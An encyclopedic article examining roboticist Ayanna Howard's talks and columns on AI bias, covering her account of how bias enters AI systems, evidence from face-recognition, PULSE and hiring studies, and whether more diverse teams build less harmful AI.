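# Ayanna Howard's Talks and Articles on AI Bias and Diversity in Technology

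## Who Ayanna Howard is and where she has spoken about AI bias

Ayanna Howard is an American roboticist and, since August 2026, the president of Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. In keynotes, interviews and magazine columns, mostly from 2018 to 2023, she has argued that AI takes on the biases of the people who build it, and that more diverse teams would build less harmful AI.

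Howard trained as an engineer at Brown University and then at the University of Southern California, and spent twelve years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on navigation for planetary rovers. Her curriculum vitae dates that job from June 1993 to June 2005 (Howard, 2019). Publicity tends to give a later start date. Robot Lotus's page *Vanity Fair* dates her "first day at NASA", when a male staff member mistook her for a secretary, to 1999. According to her CV, she had already worked at the laboratory for more than five years by then, and in 1999 she moved into its telerobotics group.

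Howard joined Georgia Tech in July 2005, where she founded a laboratory for human-robot interaction and, from January 2018, chaired the School of Interactive Computing. In 2013 she founded Zyrobotics, which makes learning and therapy products for children, including children with disabilities. Her CV lists Zyrobotics as a limited company, but Soochan (2024), in *Ayanna Howard*, calls it a nonprofit. In March 2021 she became the first woman to serve as dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and she held the post until July 2026.

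Her interest in bias grew out of her work on children's robots. In the California Science Center's podcast interview *if robots can be biased?*, from around the end of 2020, she described an early study of a therapy robot for children with autism, in which results differed between girls and boys. Her team had trained the robot on observations from clinics. Clinicians diagnose autism more often in boys, so the robot had learned mostly from boys, and nobody on the team had thought to check. She told the story from memory and gave no figures, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

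### Three terms

The clinic observations in that story were training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. Engineers feed the system examples, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The system then applies those numbers to people who were not in the examples. Quartz's *How to fix bias in AI* (2020) gives the common example of a model that learns to recognise chief executives from pictures that mostly show men. The article also points out that data can reflect a population accurately and still produce a biased model. For example, if 90 of 100 examples come from one group, a model that gets all 90 right and half of the other ten wrong scores 95% overall, and its 50% error rate for the smaller group is visible only if someone measures the groups separately.

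Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or outcomes of a computer system that are worse for some groups of people than for others. In the California Science Center interview, Howard defines it more loosely, saying that the technology's decisions "have different outcomes for different classes of individuals". She immediately added that bias is not always bad, since a woman may need a different dose of a medicine from a man. That difference also fits her definition, so identifying harmful bias requires someone to judge which differences leave a group worse off.

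Facial recognition software matches a face to an identity. It typically turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, compares the list with stored ones, and reports a match when two lists are close enough. It can miss the right person or pick the wrong one, and either error can be more common for some groups. Facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender or mood, is a different task, and evidence about one task does not automatically apply to the other. Howard does not always distinguish the two. In the same interview, she used "facial recognition" for a program that her group tested on children's facial expressions.

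Howard uses the word "robot" broadly, and it appears in many of her titles. She counts a voice assistant such as Siri as a robot because it senses its surroundings (it hears a voice), processes what it senses, and then does something that a person would once have done by hand, like changing the music. Her talks about racist or sexist robots can therefore be largely about software.

### From rovers to bias

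Howard's CV lists 129 dated talks between February 2000 and May 2019. For most of that period, the titles concern space robots, climate-research robots, children's therapy and careers in engineering. In October 2017 she joined a panel on fairness in algorithmic decisions. The word "bias" first appears in a title in March 2018, for a panel on racial bias in AI at South by Southwest, the festival in Austin. It appears in three more titles that year, for a forum at Brown and an ethics session at ICRA, a large robotics conference, both in May, and for TEDWomen in November.

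Her research had turned to bias a little earlier. She was a visiting researcher at Microsoft in June and July 2016, and a pilot study on bias in emotion recognition, with Eric Horvitz among her co-authors, followed in March 2017. Her paper with Jason Borenstein on bias and robots came out the same year.

*The Trailblazing Roboticist Tackling Diversity and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2018), a Georgia Tech notice, pointed readers to a Vanity Fair profile of Howard with the same title. Robot Lotus, which wrote the profile, describes it as a feature to support a campaign for HBO. The profile is therefore weak evidence of independent interest in her argument, though this does not make its facts wrong. In the same period, Howard was a guest on *How to Reboot Sexist Robots*, an episode of the podcast Unladylike about gendered assistants such as Alexa.

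The CV lists the TEDWomen talk as "Robots and Bias". It is probably the eleven-minute video that TED released on 28 May 2019, which TheTVDB lists as *Why we need to build robots we can trust* (2020). If so, the title changed from "bias" to "trust". Howard's work connects the faults in a machine with overtrust, her term for people's readiness to follow a machine's advice when they ought to doubt it.

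### The audiobook and the busy year around it

Howard's busiest period began in January 2020. *Human-Robot Interaction and Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) is a conversation with Lex Fridman that lasts more than an hour and a half. About seventeen minutes of it cover bias and its remedies, according to the chapter marks in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. The same year she gave the keynote in Class Central's *Hacking the Human Bias in AI* at FAT\*, a conference in Barcelona for researchers on fairness in computing. In August she appeared on American radio in Science Friday's *For These Robots, Sexism Isn't The Problem* (2020), mainly to discuss her research on robots and gender. She also worried that too few "diverse, unique voices" design the technology. She included herself in that concern, saying that however diverse she may be as a person, she still thinks like an engineer.

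Howard addressed managers in two columns for MIT Sloan Management Review. She wrote the first, on diversity in AI, with the computer scientist Charles Isbell in 2020. The second, in 2021, was about intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that the disadvantage linked to a combination of two identities, such as race and gender, is not the sum of the disadvantages linked to each. Howard addressed fellow roboticists in *Robots are not immune to bias and injustice* (Howard and Kennedy, 2020), a short article published in the journal Science Robotics on 18 November.

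Howard's longest statement from these years is *Sex, Race, and Robots* (2020), an Audible audiobook read by the actor Amandla Stenberg. It is part memoir and part explanation of AI. An Audible reviewer who got a free copy mentions job-applicant filters that had learned to associate professions with genders, speech recognition that works best for men's voices, and image searches that return different pictures for "rebellious" white and Black men. In *Data of Our Lives*, an Embedded interview for engineers who write the software inside devices, Howard said she meant the book for a general audience and had new graduates in mind. It was then available only as audio, and she expected a print version about a year and a half later. Her later book is *Rebooting the Machines*.

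Several interviews accompanied the audiobook. Marketplace covered it for radio listeners in *Should robots have gender or ethnicity?*, and Demaitre (2020) covered it for the robotics trade press in *Sex, Race, and Robots author Ayanna Howard discusses how to identify, fight bias*. TWIML AI's *How to Be Human in the Age of AI with Ayanna Howard* (2021) was released to a machine-learning audience on 1 March 2021, the day Howard started as dean. An earlier TWIML AI episode, *Trust in Human-Robot/AI Interactions with Ayanna Howard*, was mostly about trust.

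### One abstract, two audiences

On 12 November 2020, Howard gave an online talk to the University of Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, listed on Talks.cam as *How Could a Robot be Racist? Evaluating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2021 she gave a keynote at Robotics: Science and Systems, a research conference for roboticists, which published the abstract as *How Could a Robot be Sexist? Evaluating Bias in Artificial Intelligence*.

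The abstracts are also nearly identical. Both open with the same four sentences, beginning "Artificial Intelligence is rare. Artificial stupidity is more common", and then describe biases that are "infecting" the next generation of machines and harming "humans of all genders and races". The Cambridge version has "Artificial Intelligence" where the version for the robotics conference has "robotic systems". The Cambridge abstract also mentions Howard's experience as one of the few Black women in robotics and offers "developers and users" tools to curb their overtrust. The conference abstract omits her experience and the issue of overtrust, and offers "researchers" tools to increase the good effects and limit the bad ones.

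Most of the wording the two abstracts share also appears in the blurb for *Sex, Race, and Robots*, so the talk looks like a lecture version of the book, adjusted for the audience. According to the Audible page, the biases are those of "the tech world", and a profession that "largely lacks women and Black people" produces machines that think like their makers. This is Howard's workforce diversity claim, that a more diverse AI workforce produces less biased and less harmful AI, and neither abstract states it. She may well have made the point in both talks. The matching abstracts show that the talks were described the same way, but not that they had the same content, and the Cambridge notice has no recording to check.

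Howard had a second reusable talk, on overtrust. SIGCHI's *Understanding and Mitigating Bias and Human Overtrust in Robotics and AI* (2021), an abstract for researchers in human-computer interaction, begins "People tend to overtrust sophisticated computing devices". An abstract from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2022), apparently for her lecture at that year's American Control Conference, begins the same way. In this talk, she presents bias as something people absorb because they defer to the machine. The idea was already in the abstract for her keynote to a human-robot interaction conference, in Robohub's *HRI 2020 Keynote* (2020).

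UC Santa Cruz's *Ayanna Howard* (2023) lists a later talk with diversity in its title, "A Roboticist's Story: How AI and Diversity of Thought Drive Innovation". The page dates the talk 11 October 2023 but places it in the university's 2022–23 series, so the year could be a mistake. The page includes a biography but no abstract.

### Dates, audiences and surviving material

The interviews are more useful than the keynotes for working out what Howard argues. In the transcripts from Embedded, Science Friday and the California Science Center, a host pushes her to explain herself, while for several of the formal talks only a title or a paragraph of advance publicity is available.

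| Date | Venue | Audience | Topic | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | South by Southwest, Austin | Festival public | Racial bias in AI | Title |
| May 2018 | ICRA ethics forum, Brisbane | Roboticists | Why trust and bias matter to them | Title |
| September 2018 | TEDxBermuda | General public | Trust between people and robots | Video |
| November 2018 | TEDWomen, Palm Springs | General public | Robots and bias | Probably the TED video of May 2019 |
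| 17 January 2020 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Technology listeners | Robot ethics, including bias | Recording, transcript |
| 2020 | FAT\* keynote, Barcelona | Fairness researchers | Human bias in AI | Recording |
| 14 August 2020 | Science Friday | Radio listeners | Robots, gender and trust | Recording, transcript |
| 2020 | MIT Sloan Management Review | Managers | Diversity in AI | Published column |
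| 2020 | *Sex, Race, and Robots* | General public | Bias in AI, with memoir | Audiobook |
| 12 November 2020 | University of Cambridge, online | University and public | "How Could a Robot be Racist?" | Abstract |
| 1 March 2021 | TWIML AI | Machine-learning practitioners | The audiobook; data and models as sources of bias | Recording, summary |
| 5 March 2021 | SIGCHI | Human-computer interaction researchers | Bias and overtrust | Abstract |
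| After March 2021 | Embedded | Device engineers | The audiobook; bias in data, code and testing | Transcript |
| 2021 | Robotics: Science and Systems keynote | Roboticists | "How Could a Robot be Sexist?" | Abstract, video |
| 2021 | MIT Sloan Management Review | Managers | Intersectionality and AI | Published column |
| 11 October 2023 | UC Santa Cruz | University | Diversity of thought and innovation | Title |

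## How bias gets into AI systems, in her account

Howard traces AI bias to people, whose prejudices shape their decisions. Engineers then train machines on records of those decisions. As she told DataIQ, a trade outlet for data professionals, "all of our historical biases are put into the machine". Engineers also choose what each machine should predict and on whom to test it. Because they make these choices, she holds them responsible for the result.

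Howard gives her fullest account of how bias gets into AI systems in *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations* (2017), written with Jason Borenstein, who works on ethics at Georgia Tech's School of Public Policy. They mostly use "bias" to mean treating someone unfairly because of a perceived trait such as race or gender, often without noticing.

### Old decisions as data

One of their cases is image search, which returned mostly men for "doctors" and mostly women for "nurses". They expect the objection that a search engine only reflects the world, since about 90% of American nurses are women. They answer that 34% of American physicians were women in 2015, so the results for "doctors" don't just reflect the profession. But the 34% figure doesn't show a distortion by itself, because an accurate page of results would still have about two men for every woman. They would also need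 the share of women among the pictures, which they don't give.

In a 2019 article for the software company Nutanix, Howard wrote that Amazon trained its recruiting software to vet applicants using data on ten years of successful hires. Most applications in those years came from men, and the software learned to filter out women. In her telling, the data scientists caused this unintentionally by overlooking who was in their data.

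In late 2020 she also told The Robot Report that many medical studies take their data and parameters from men, "even for pregnancy pills". She named no study, so the pill example is hard to check. Howard and Borenstein do cite a 2004 study that found medical dictation software recognised men's voices more accurately than women's.

### When biased data favours the group it was biased against

Rambachan and Roth (2020) built a mathematical model in *Bias In, Bias Out?* and found that biased data doesn't always produce a biased system. Under some conditions, the more prejudiced the people who generated the data, the better the algorithm treats the group they were prejudiced against. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

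Their main example is police searches. An officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband and searches when the estimate reaches a threshold, *c*. A biased officer uses a lower threshold for Black pedestrians, *c* − τ, where τ measures the bias. The officer also sees things that never enter the records, such as the person's behavior. The data scientist learns whether someone had contraband only if an officer searched that person.

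Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that one in five pedestrians of either race behaves suspiciously. Half of those carry contraband, as do 5% of everyone else, which makes 14% overall. Officers search white pedestrians only when they behave suspiciously, but they search every Black pedestrian. An algorithm that knows race but not behaviour would then learn these rates:

| What the algorithm predicts | Training sample | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
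|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | People searched | 14% | 50% |
| Being searched | Everyone | 100% | 20% |
| Being searched and found with contraband | Everyone | 14% | 10% |

The algorithm that predicts contraband from past searches rates white pedestrians as far riskier, because the white people in those searches had all been behaving suspiciously. If officers had searched only suspicious people of both races, it would have estimated a 50% risk for both groups. The other two algorithms inherit the officers' bias.

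The reversal needs several conditions:

- The records show outcomes only for people whom the decision-maker selected.
- The decision-maker discriminates by applying a different threshold to one group, and acts on relevant information that the records lack.
- The outcome itself is recorded honestly. Officers who plant evidence, or ignore it, break this condition.
- The data scientist trains on that outcome, among the selected people only, and makes no correction for how they were selected.
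- The algorithm knows each person's group or can work it out from other details. If it can do so only partly, the effect can go either way.

Rambachan and Roth also ran a simulation on New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013. They varied the bias artificially and got the pattern their theorems predict. This checked their mathematics on realistic data, but they didn't observe a working police algorithm that favoured Black pedestrians, and they don't claim that an algorithm with reversed bias is fair.

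The same logic applies to hiring. A manager who demands more of Black applicants hires only the very strong ones, so an algorithm trained on employees' later performance would rate Black applicants highly. An algorithm trained to predict whom the manager hires would reproduce the manager's bias. Howard's remark to DataIQ is therefore too strong as a general rule, but her Amazon example is still valid because the tool, as she describes it, learned from hiring decisions.

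### What designers choose

By the time of her Embedded interview, Howard had rejected the idea that more data would be enough to fix bias. Developers set a model's parameters, people label the examples, and someone has to decide what the system should predict, such as the interest rate on a loan or its size. Rambachan and Roth's result supports her, because the pedestrians and officers are the same throughout the table above, but which group looks dangerous depends on the choice of target and sample.

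Howard gave the camera as an example of a biased design choice that didn't involve machine learning. As she had heard the story, older cameras used a range of colours that left out darker skin tones, so dark-skinned and lighter-skinned Black women looked the same in photos. Manufacturers fixed this only after chocolate and furniture companies complained that they couldn't see the browns in their products.

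Default voices are another such choice. Most voice assistants come with a female one. Howard told The Robot Report that this is because about 95% of administrative assistants are women, so people expect a female voice. She worries that users get used to giving orders to a female voice that never objects, and then carry the habit over to women.

Howard expected people to trust a robot more when its apparent gender matched the stereotype for its job, such as a female robot nurse, but the results of two studies surprised her. In *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), which she wrote with De'Aira Bryant and Borenstein, and in a companion study, humanoid robots introduced themselves by video to people recruited online. Some robots used a male name and voice, some used a female name and voice, and some just said "Hi" in a neutral voice. The participants judged how competent robots would be at various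 jobs. The two studies had 200 participants in total, mostly college-educated, according to Georgia Tech's *People Think Robots Are Pretty Incompetent and Not Funny, New Study Says*.

The robot's gender made no significant difference to people's trust in its competence. Perceived competence at the job predicted trust better than the gender of either the robot or the person. People expected robots to be good package deliverers and receptionists, decent servers and tour guides, and bad nurses, surgeons and comedians. Howard said on Science Friday that "in general, people don't trust any robot", which is a stronger claim than these ratings support.

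Howard wondered whether participants' low opinions of robots had masked any sexism. With only 200 people across two studies, a small effect could also have gone undetected, and watching a robot introduce itself is very different from being nursed by one. Nor does the experiment test her worry about voice assistants, which concerns habits that form over months of use. Participants did still perceive gender in the neutral-voiced robots, most often taking them for male. Howard concluded that developers should leave gender to the user.

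She has a similar view of race. On Science Friday, she described an earlier study in which other researchers found that people were quicker to shoot a robot presented as Black. Those researchers had first asked participants what race the robot was. When her own group left out that question, she said, people just saw robots.

### Responsibility and the Dallas robot

"Bias in AI is the responsibility of the designer," Howard told The Robot Report. The argument for this is in the 2017 paper, which draws on the philosopher Jules Holroyd. Much bias is unconscious, so nobody can expect roboticists to change their attitudes on demand, but people can hold them accountable for the effects of those attitudes once they are built into a product. Howard also gave engineers a more practical reason to care. She noted that after a self-driving Uber killed someone, the safety driver faced charges and the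 company did not, and she thought programmers could be charged next.

The paper's most striking case is from Dallas in July 2016. Police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to Micah Johnson, a Black man who had shot and killed five officers, and detonated the explosives. Howard and Borenstein found it "disconcerting" that police and military robots would one day have more freedom to decide whether to kill. But the Star Tribune reported that the Dallas robot was remote-controlled, so police made every decision and no algorithm was involved that could have been biased.

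Howard and Borenstein's argument is about a later machine, a patrol robot. It can't watch everyone in a crowd equally closely, so its designers have to give it some rule for where to look. If they copy the way human officers profile people, bias enters through that rule, before the robot has decided anything about any individual. Howard and Borenstein suggest changing only the person's recorded race to test whether the robot's decision changes. This would catch a rule that uses race directly but miss one that relies on neighbourhood or clothing.

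### Why she thinks no system will be free of bias

Howard told Embedded that she doesn't believe anyone can remove bias "as long as people exist". Her goal is a machine as good as the least biased human. In their paper, she and Borenstein give psychological reasons why bias persists. Biases begin forming in early childhood, they may have evolved as shortcuts for spotting danger, and making people aware of them doesn't reliably change what they do.

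That is a good argument that designers will keep having biases, but it doesn't show that every system will, because a team can measure a gap in error rates and close it whatever its members believe. She is more convincing later in the same interview, when she says that nobody has agreed on whose criteria define fairness. Rambachan and Roth cite a proof that an algorithm can't satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once when the underlying rates of risk differ between groups. So even designers with no prejudice could build a system that is fair by one definition and unfair by another.

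### Face software in 2018 and 2026

The best-known evidence for Howard's account is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded each face by skin type, and tested how accurately commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified gender. Every product had an error rate of 0.8% or less for lighter-skinned men, but the worst one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Howard has described this as a study of facial recognition rather than gender classification, and its figures are more than eight years old.

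The main source on facial recognition itself is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit. A false match happens when software accepts pictures of two different people as the same person. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one algorithm's false match rates from the agency's 2019 report, which were 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women, the latter ten times the rate for white men. The association, which represents the industry, stresses that all these rates are low.

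The newest figures come from a talk in June 2026 by NIST's Patrick Grother. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, showed how often one algorithm, with one fixed threshold, confused two different men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country:

| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghana is about 15 times the rate for Poland. These figures come from a single algorithm tested only on men, with results grouped by birthplace, so they can't be compared with Gender Shades to show a trend. They do show that large gaps still exist in software that rarely makes mistakes.

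NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, separates two kinds of error. Failures to match two pictures of the same person depend heavily on photography, including poor exposure of dark skin, much as in Howard's camera story. False matches between different people occur even with excellent pictures, and one possible cause is training data with too few examples of a group, which fits her account of data.

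Designers don't fully control how people use their systems, though. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the US, mostly of Black people, linked to false matches by March 2026. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. The software had matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Either a better algorithm or more careful police work might have helped him.

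### Intersectionality and what single averages hide

In *Real Talk*, her 2021 MIT Sloan Management Review column on intersectionality, Howard starts with Crenshaw's account of a case against General Motors. The court would consider discrimination by race or by sex, but not discrimination against Black women as such. Howard argues that most AI developers make the same mistake when they measure errors by one trait at a time.

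Her wage example doesn't support the line she quotes from Crenshaw very well, which describes the combined experience as "greater than the sum". In 2019, she writes, women earned 82 cents for every dollar men earned, and Black women earned 91 cents for each dollar Black men earned but 61 cents for each dollar white men earned. Those figures imply that Black men earned about 67 cents for each dollar white men earned, a gap of 33 cents. She gives no figure for white women, but if the 18-cent gap for all women stands in for theirs, adding the two gaps predicts that Black women would earn 49 cents. They earned 61, so the combined gap is smaller than the sum.

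An invented audit shows her point about AI more clearly. Suppose a company tests a face system on 1,000 people:

| Group | Faces | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Darker-skinned women | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The overall error rate is 8.4%. The system makes 70 errors on 400 women's faces, or 17.5%, and the same number on 400 darker-skinned people's faces. The error rate for darker-skinned women is 30%, but the company couldn't see this in those figures or work it out from the other groups. The rate is 1% for lighter-skinned men, and four percentage points higher for both lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. Adding both increases to the 1% base predicts a rate of 9% for darker-skinned women, or 18 errors, but there were 60. Only an intersectional audit, which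 reports errors for combined groups, would find the problem.

Howard's column gives companies four steps:

1. Identify the combined groups who use or are affected by the system, including by age and disability, and note which of them have an advantage.
2. Compare the system's statistics across those groups.
3. Ask what the differences reveal about the system and about the company's own processes. She calls this perhaps the most important step.
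4. Design a model that deliberately "overserves" the groups with few examples. She says research has found that this improves results for well-represented groups too, but she doesn't name the research.

Comparing groups gets harder as the number of groups grows. If the company split its 200 darker-skinned women evenly into five age bands, each band would have 40 faces, and at a 5% error rate it would expect two errors in each. One more or one fewer error would change a band's rate to 7.5% or 2.5%.

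Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, object to this way of using intersectionality. They reviewed 30 papers on AI and intersectionality and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced it to getting good results on some fairness statistic across subgroups. Nearly all the papers (97%) dealt in some way with the complexity of overlapping identities, but only 53% touched on power, and a paper could qualify by answering a single question about it. Ovalle and colleagues don't reject subgroup statistics, but they object that researchers stop there, when intersectionality began as a way to study why some groups are worse off and to change that.

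Howard's column is partly open to this criticism. Three of her steps are about finding groups, measuring them and adjusting the model. Her question about a company's own processes goes further, but she says little about who decides where a system will be used. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, where staff confronted customers over bad matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Even software with identical error rates for every group would have led to more false accusations in those neighbourhoods, because Rite Aid mostly used it there.

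## Whether more diverse teams build less harmful AI

In June 2020, a Twitter user fed a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a new program that turns blurry faces into sharp ones, and got back the face of a white man. Howard and Charles Isbell open their 2020 MIT Sloan Management Review column, *Diversity in AI*, with this case. They ask why nobody thought to test the program on people of colour, and answer that people of colour were missing from the field and nobody had noticed.

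The program, PULSE, came from Duke University. It invents a new face rather than recovering the original, as Menon, Damian and colleagues explain in *PULSE* (2020). It starts with a random face from StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on photos from Flickr. It shrinks that face, compares the result with the blurry input, and adjusts the face to bring the two closer, repeating these steps a hundred times. Many different faces shrink to the same 16-by-16 grid of pixels, so the output is only one of many possible matches. In tests reported in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020), PULSE changed the apparent race of 76.4% of Black faces, 34.3% of Asian faces and 0.5% of white faces.

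### The argument between LeCun and Gebru

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained the Obama picture on Twitter by writing that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, a co-author of Gender Shades who then co-led AI ethics at Google, objected that experts had repeatedly said bias can't be reduced to data. She pointed him to a tutorial she had just given. The tutorial's main message, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, was that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics.

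LeCun answered that he had never said systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He meant that in this work the bias clearly came from the data. Andrey Kurenkov, who reconstructed the exchange for The Gradient, thought people could reasonably have read the first tweet either way. LeCun ended a 17-tweet thread by asking for a "non-emotional and rational" discussion. Many researchers took this as a put-down of Gebru, a Black woman to whom he had just explained her own subject, while others saw only an attempt at rational debate. A few days later he wrote that he admired Gebru's work and hoped they could work together against bias.

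LeCun was roughly half right about PULSE itself. Menon and colleagues also suspect StyleGAN, and cite an analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% were Black. They tried starting the search from many random points and saw no effect. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN by changing the search, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020).

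Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran a cleaner test with cats and dogs in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. With a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. With a generator trained on 80% cats, it turned 98% of the dogs into cats.

Jalal and colleagues explain how an algorithm can widen an imbalance in the data. Suppose a blurry picture is twice as likely to come from any given cat as from any given dog, but dogs are four times as common. The chance that the picture shows a dog is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds. If no picture is clearer than this, a program that always picks the likelier animal will draw a dog every time. Jalal and colleagues propose choosing the animal at random in proportion to the chances, so that the program draws a dog two times in three and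 a cat one time in three. In theory, as many dogs then become cats as cats become dogs. Each cat is still four times as likely as each dog to come out wrong, because the same number of errors is spread over four times as many dogs. So the data created a gap, as LeCun held, and the choice of algorithm made it much wider, which fits Gebru's objection.

### Why nobody tested it

Howard and Isbell don't take sides on the technical question. They are more interested in the missing test, and Menon and colleagues' explanation for it has little to do with who was on the team. Menon and colleagues had evaluated PULSE on CelebA HQ, the accepted benchmark for this task, which was a collection of celebrity photos that was almost 90% white. They write that because everyone used it, bias in the field "may go unnoticed".

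Deborah Raji, who researches AI accountability, told The Verge that the failure to test probably reflected a lack of diversity among the people who build such systems. Both explanations could be true, since people also chose the benchmark. But a Black researcher who followed the field's normal practice would have got the same reassuring scores. She would have found the fault only by running extra tests, such as trying a photo of herself.

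Chris Crawford, a professor at the University of Alabama, had a similar experience. He told the Star Tribune that when he was in Silicon Valley, developers more than once tested a system on him and it didn't work. "You know why it's not working, right?" he would ask them. With PULSE, members of the public found the problem almost at once after someone posted an easy-to-run version of the code.

Menon and colleagues then tested PULSE on FairFace, a more balanced collection, using 100 faces per subgroup. They counted how often the program found any face that shrank to the right pixels, and it succeeded for 79.2% of Black faces and 83.4% of white ones. But the white face it produced for Obama also counts as a success by this measure, because it shrinks to the right pixels. Menon and colleagues admit that the measure is lacking. So testing on people of colour wasn't enough, because someone also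 had to ask whether the new face still looked like the same kind of person.

### The claim in three premises

Howard's workforce diversity claim needs three premises:

1. The people who develop AI are alike in ways that affect what they notice.
2. People are more likely to notice failures that touch lives like their own.
3. Those who notice a failure can get the product changed.

Howard gave a newer version of the argument in June 2026, shortly before she took over at Spelman. In *Spelman's new president has some thoughts on AI*, an interview for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution by Dalton (2026), she said that people aren't "asking the right questions in the rooms". Her example was campus security cameras that use facial recognition, which has wrongly identified Black and brown people as suspects. She wanted someone in the room to ask how a college could use it responsibly.

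This version covers people who buy and use AI as well as those who build it, and it is easier to defend. Someone has to raise the question, but they could have learned to ask it in a course. Howard said in the same interview that she wants Spelman students to use their understanding of ethics to say "maybe we shouldn't do this".

The first premise is partly true. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) make much the same argument as Howard in *No computation without representation*. They cite a 2018 survey of doctoral programmes in the US and Canada in which 77.7% of computer science students were men and only 2.0% were Black, but 62.6% came from another country. The field is therefore uniform in some respects and mixed in others, so anyone relying on the premise has to specify which differences matter.

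### Who notices bias

Chen, Jang and Sundar tested something close to the second premise in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025). In three online experiments, they showed 769 people a prototype meant to recognise emotions, along with pictures from its training data. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the sad ones were Black. Most participants noticed nothing wrong. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the Black participants in the last experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, were more likely to see the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

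This supports a narrow version of the premise. People were better at noticing bias against their own group, which is a reason to have many groups on a team, but it doesn't suggest that members of one minority will spot problems for another. Trained engineers might do better than the participants, who were members of the public. Participants relied much more on how the system performed than on its training data, so showing a team the system's error rates for each group might help more than asking the team to inspect the data.

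People can be concerned about groups other than their own. In the student survey from *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), 75.0% of women and 38.2% of men were concerned that minorities are underrepresented in training data. But the survey measured only concern, and developers who are concerned about a problem may still fail to find it.

The most direct evidence about developers comes from interviews. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. A member of the team working on a sign-language translator said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked". Another interviewee described a team that revised its data to include people with vitiligo, a condition that leaves pale patches on the skin, because standard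 models had failed to represent them.

The deaf colleague is a convincing example, because hearing engineers would have had to learn what that colleague already knew. But de Souza Santos and colleagues didn't measure whether any product became less biased. They asked people how diversity helps to deal with bias, and nobody emphasised a drawback. They acknowledge that the interviewees weren't anonymous and may have given the answers that sounded best. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it reports under five hours of recordings from interviews that lasted 23 to 42 minutes each. Three people filled in questionnaires instead, but the other 22 should have produced more than eight hours.

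Practitioners interviewed for *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) likewise named similar backgrounds within a team as a warning sign of bias, and they counted professional and life experience as well as demographics. These interviews show that developers find Howard's mechanism plausible and can give examples of it, but they don't show how often it works.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

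Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this question in *Biased Programmers?*. About 400 engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details that appear on a job application. Most were in a university machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each algorithm then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

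The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased sample | The reminder, plus a short paper on correcting for a biased sample |

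The biased sample contained people who fitted common expectations about who is good at maths. Cowgill and colleagues also randomly varied the engineers' incentives within each condition. They checked the algorithms for discrimination by giving them pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About two thirds of the benefit of better data came from the data directly, and the other third came because engineers with good data worked harder and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but it did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guidance did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it and ended up with worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder.

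Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. Engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers did no better. This counts against a simple version of Howard's claim, in which a woman builds a fairer product because she is a woman. Howard's remark that she still thinks like an engineer suggests a possible reason. The engineers in the experiment had similar training and the same data, which may have mattered more than their backgrounds.

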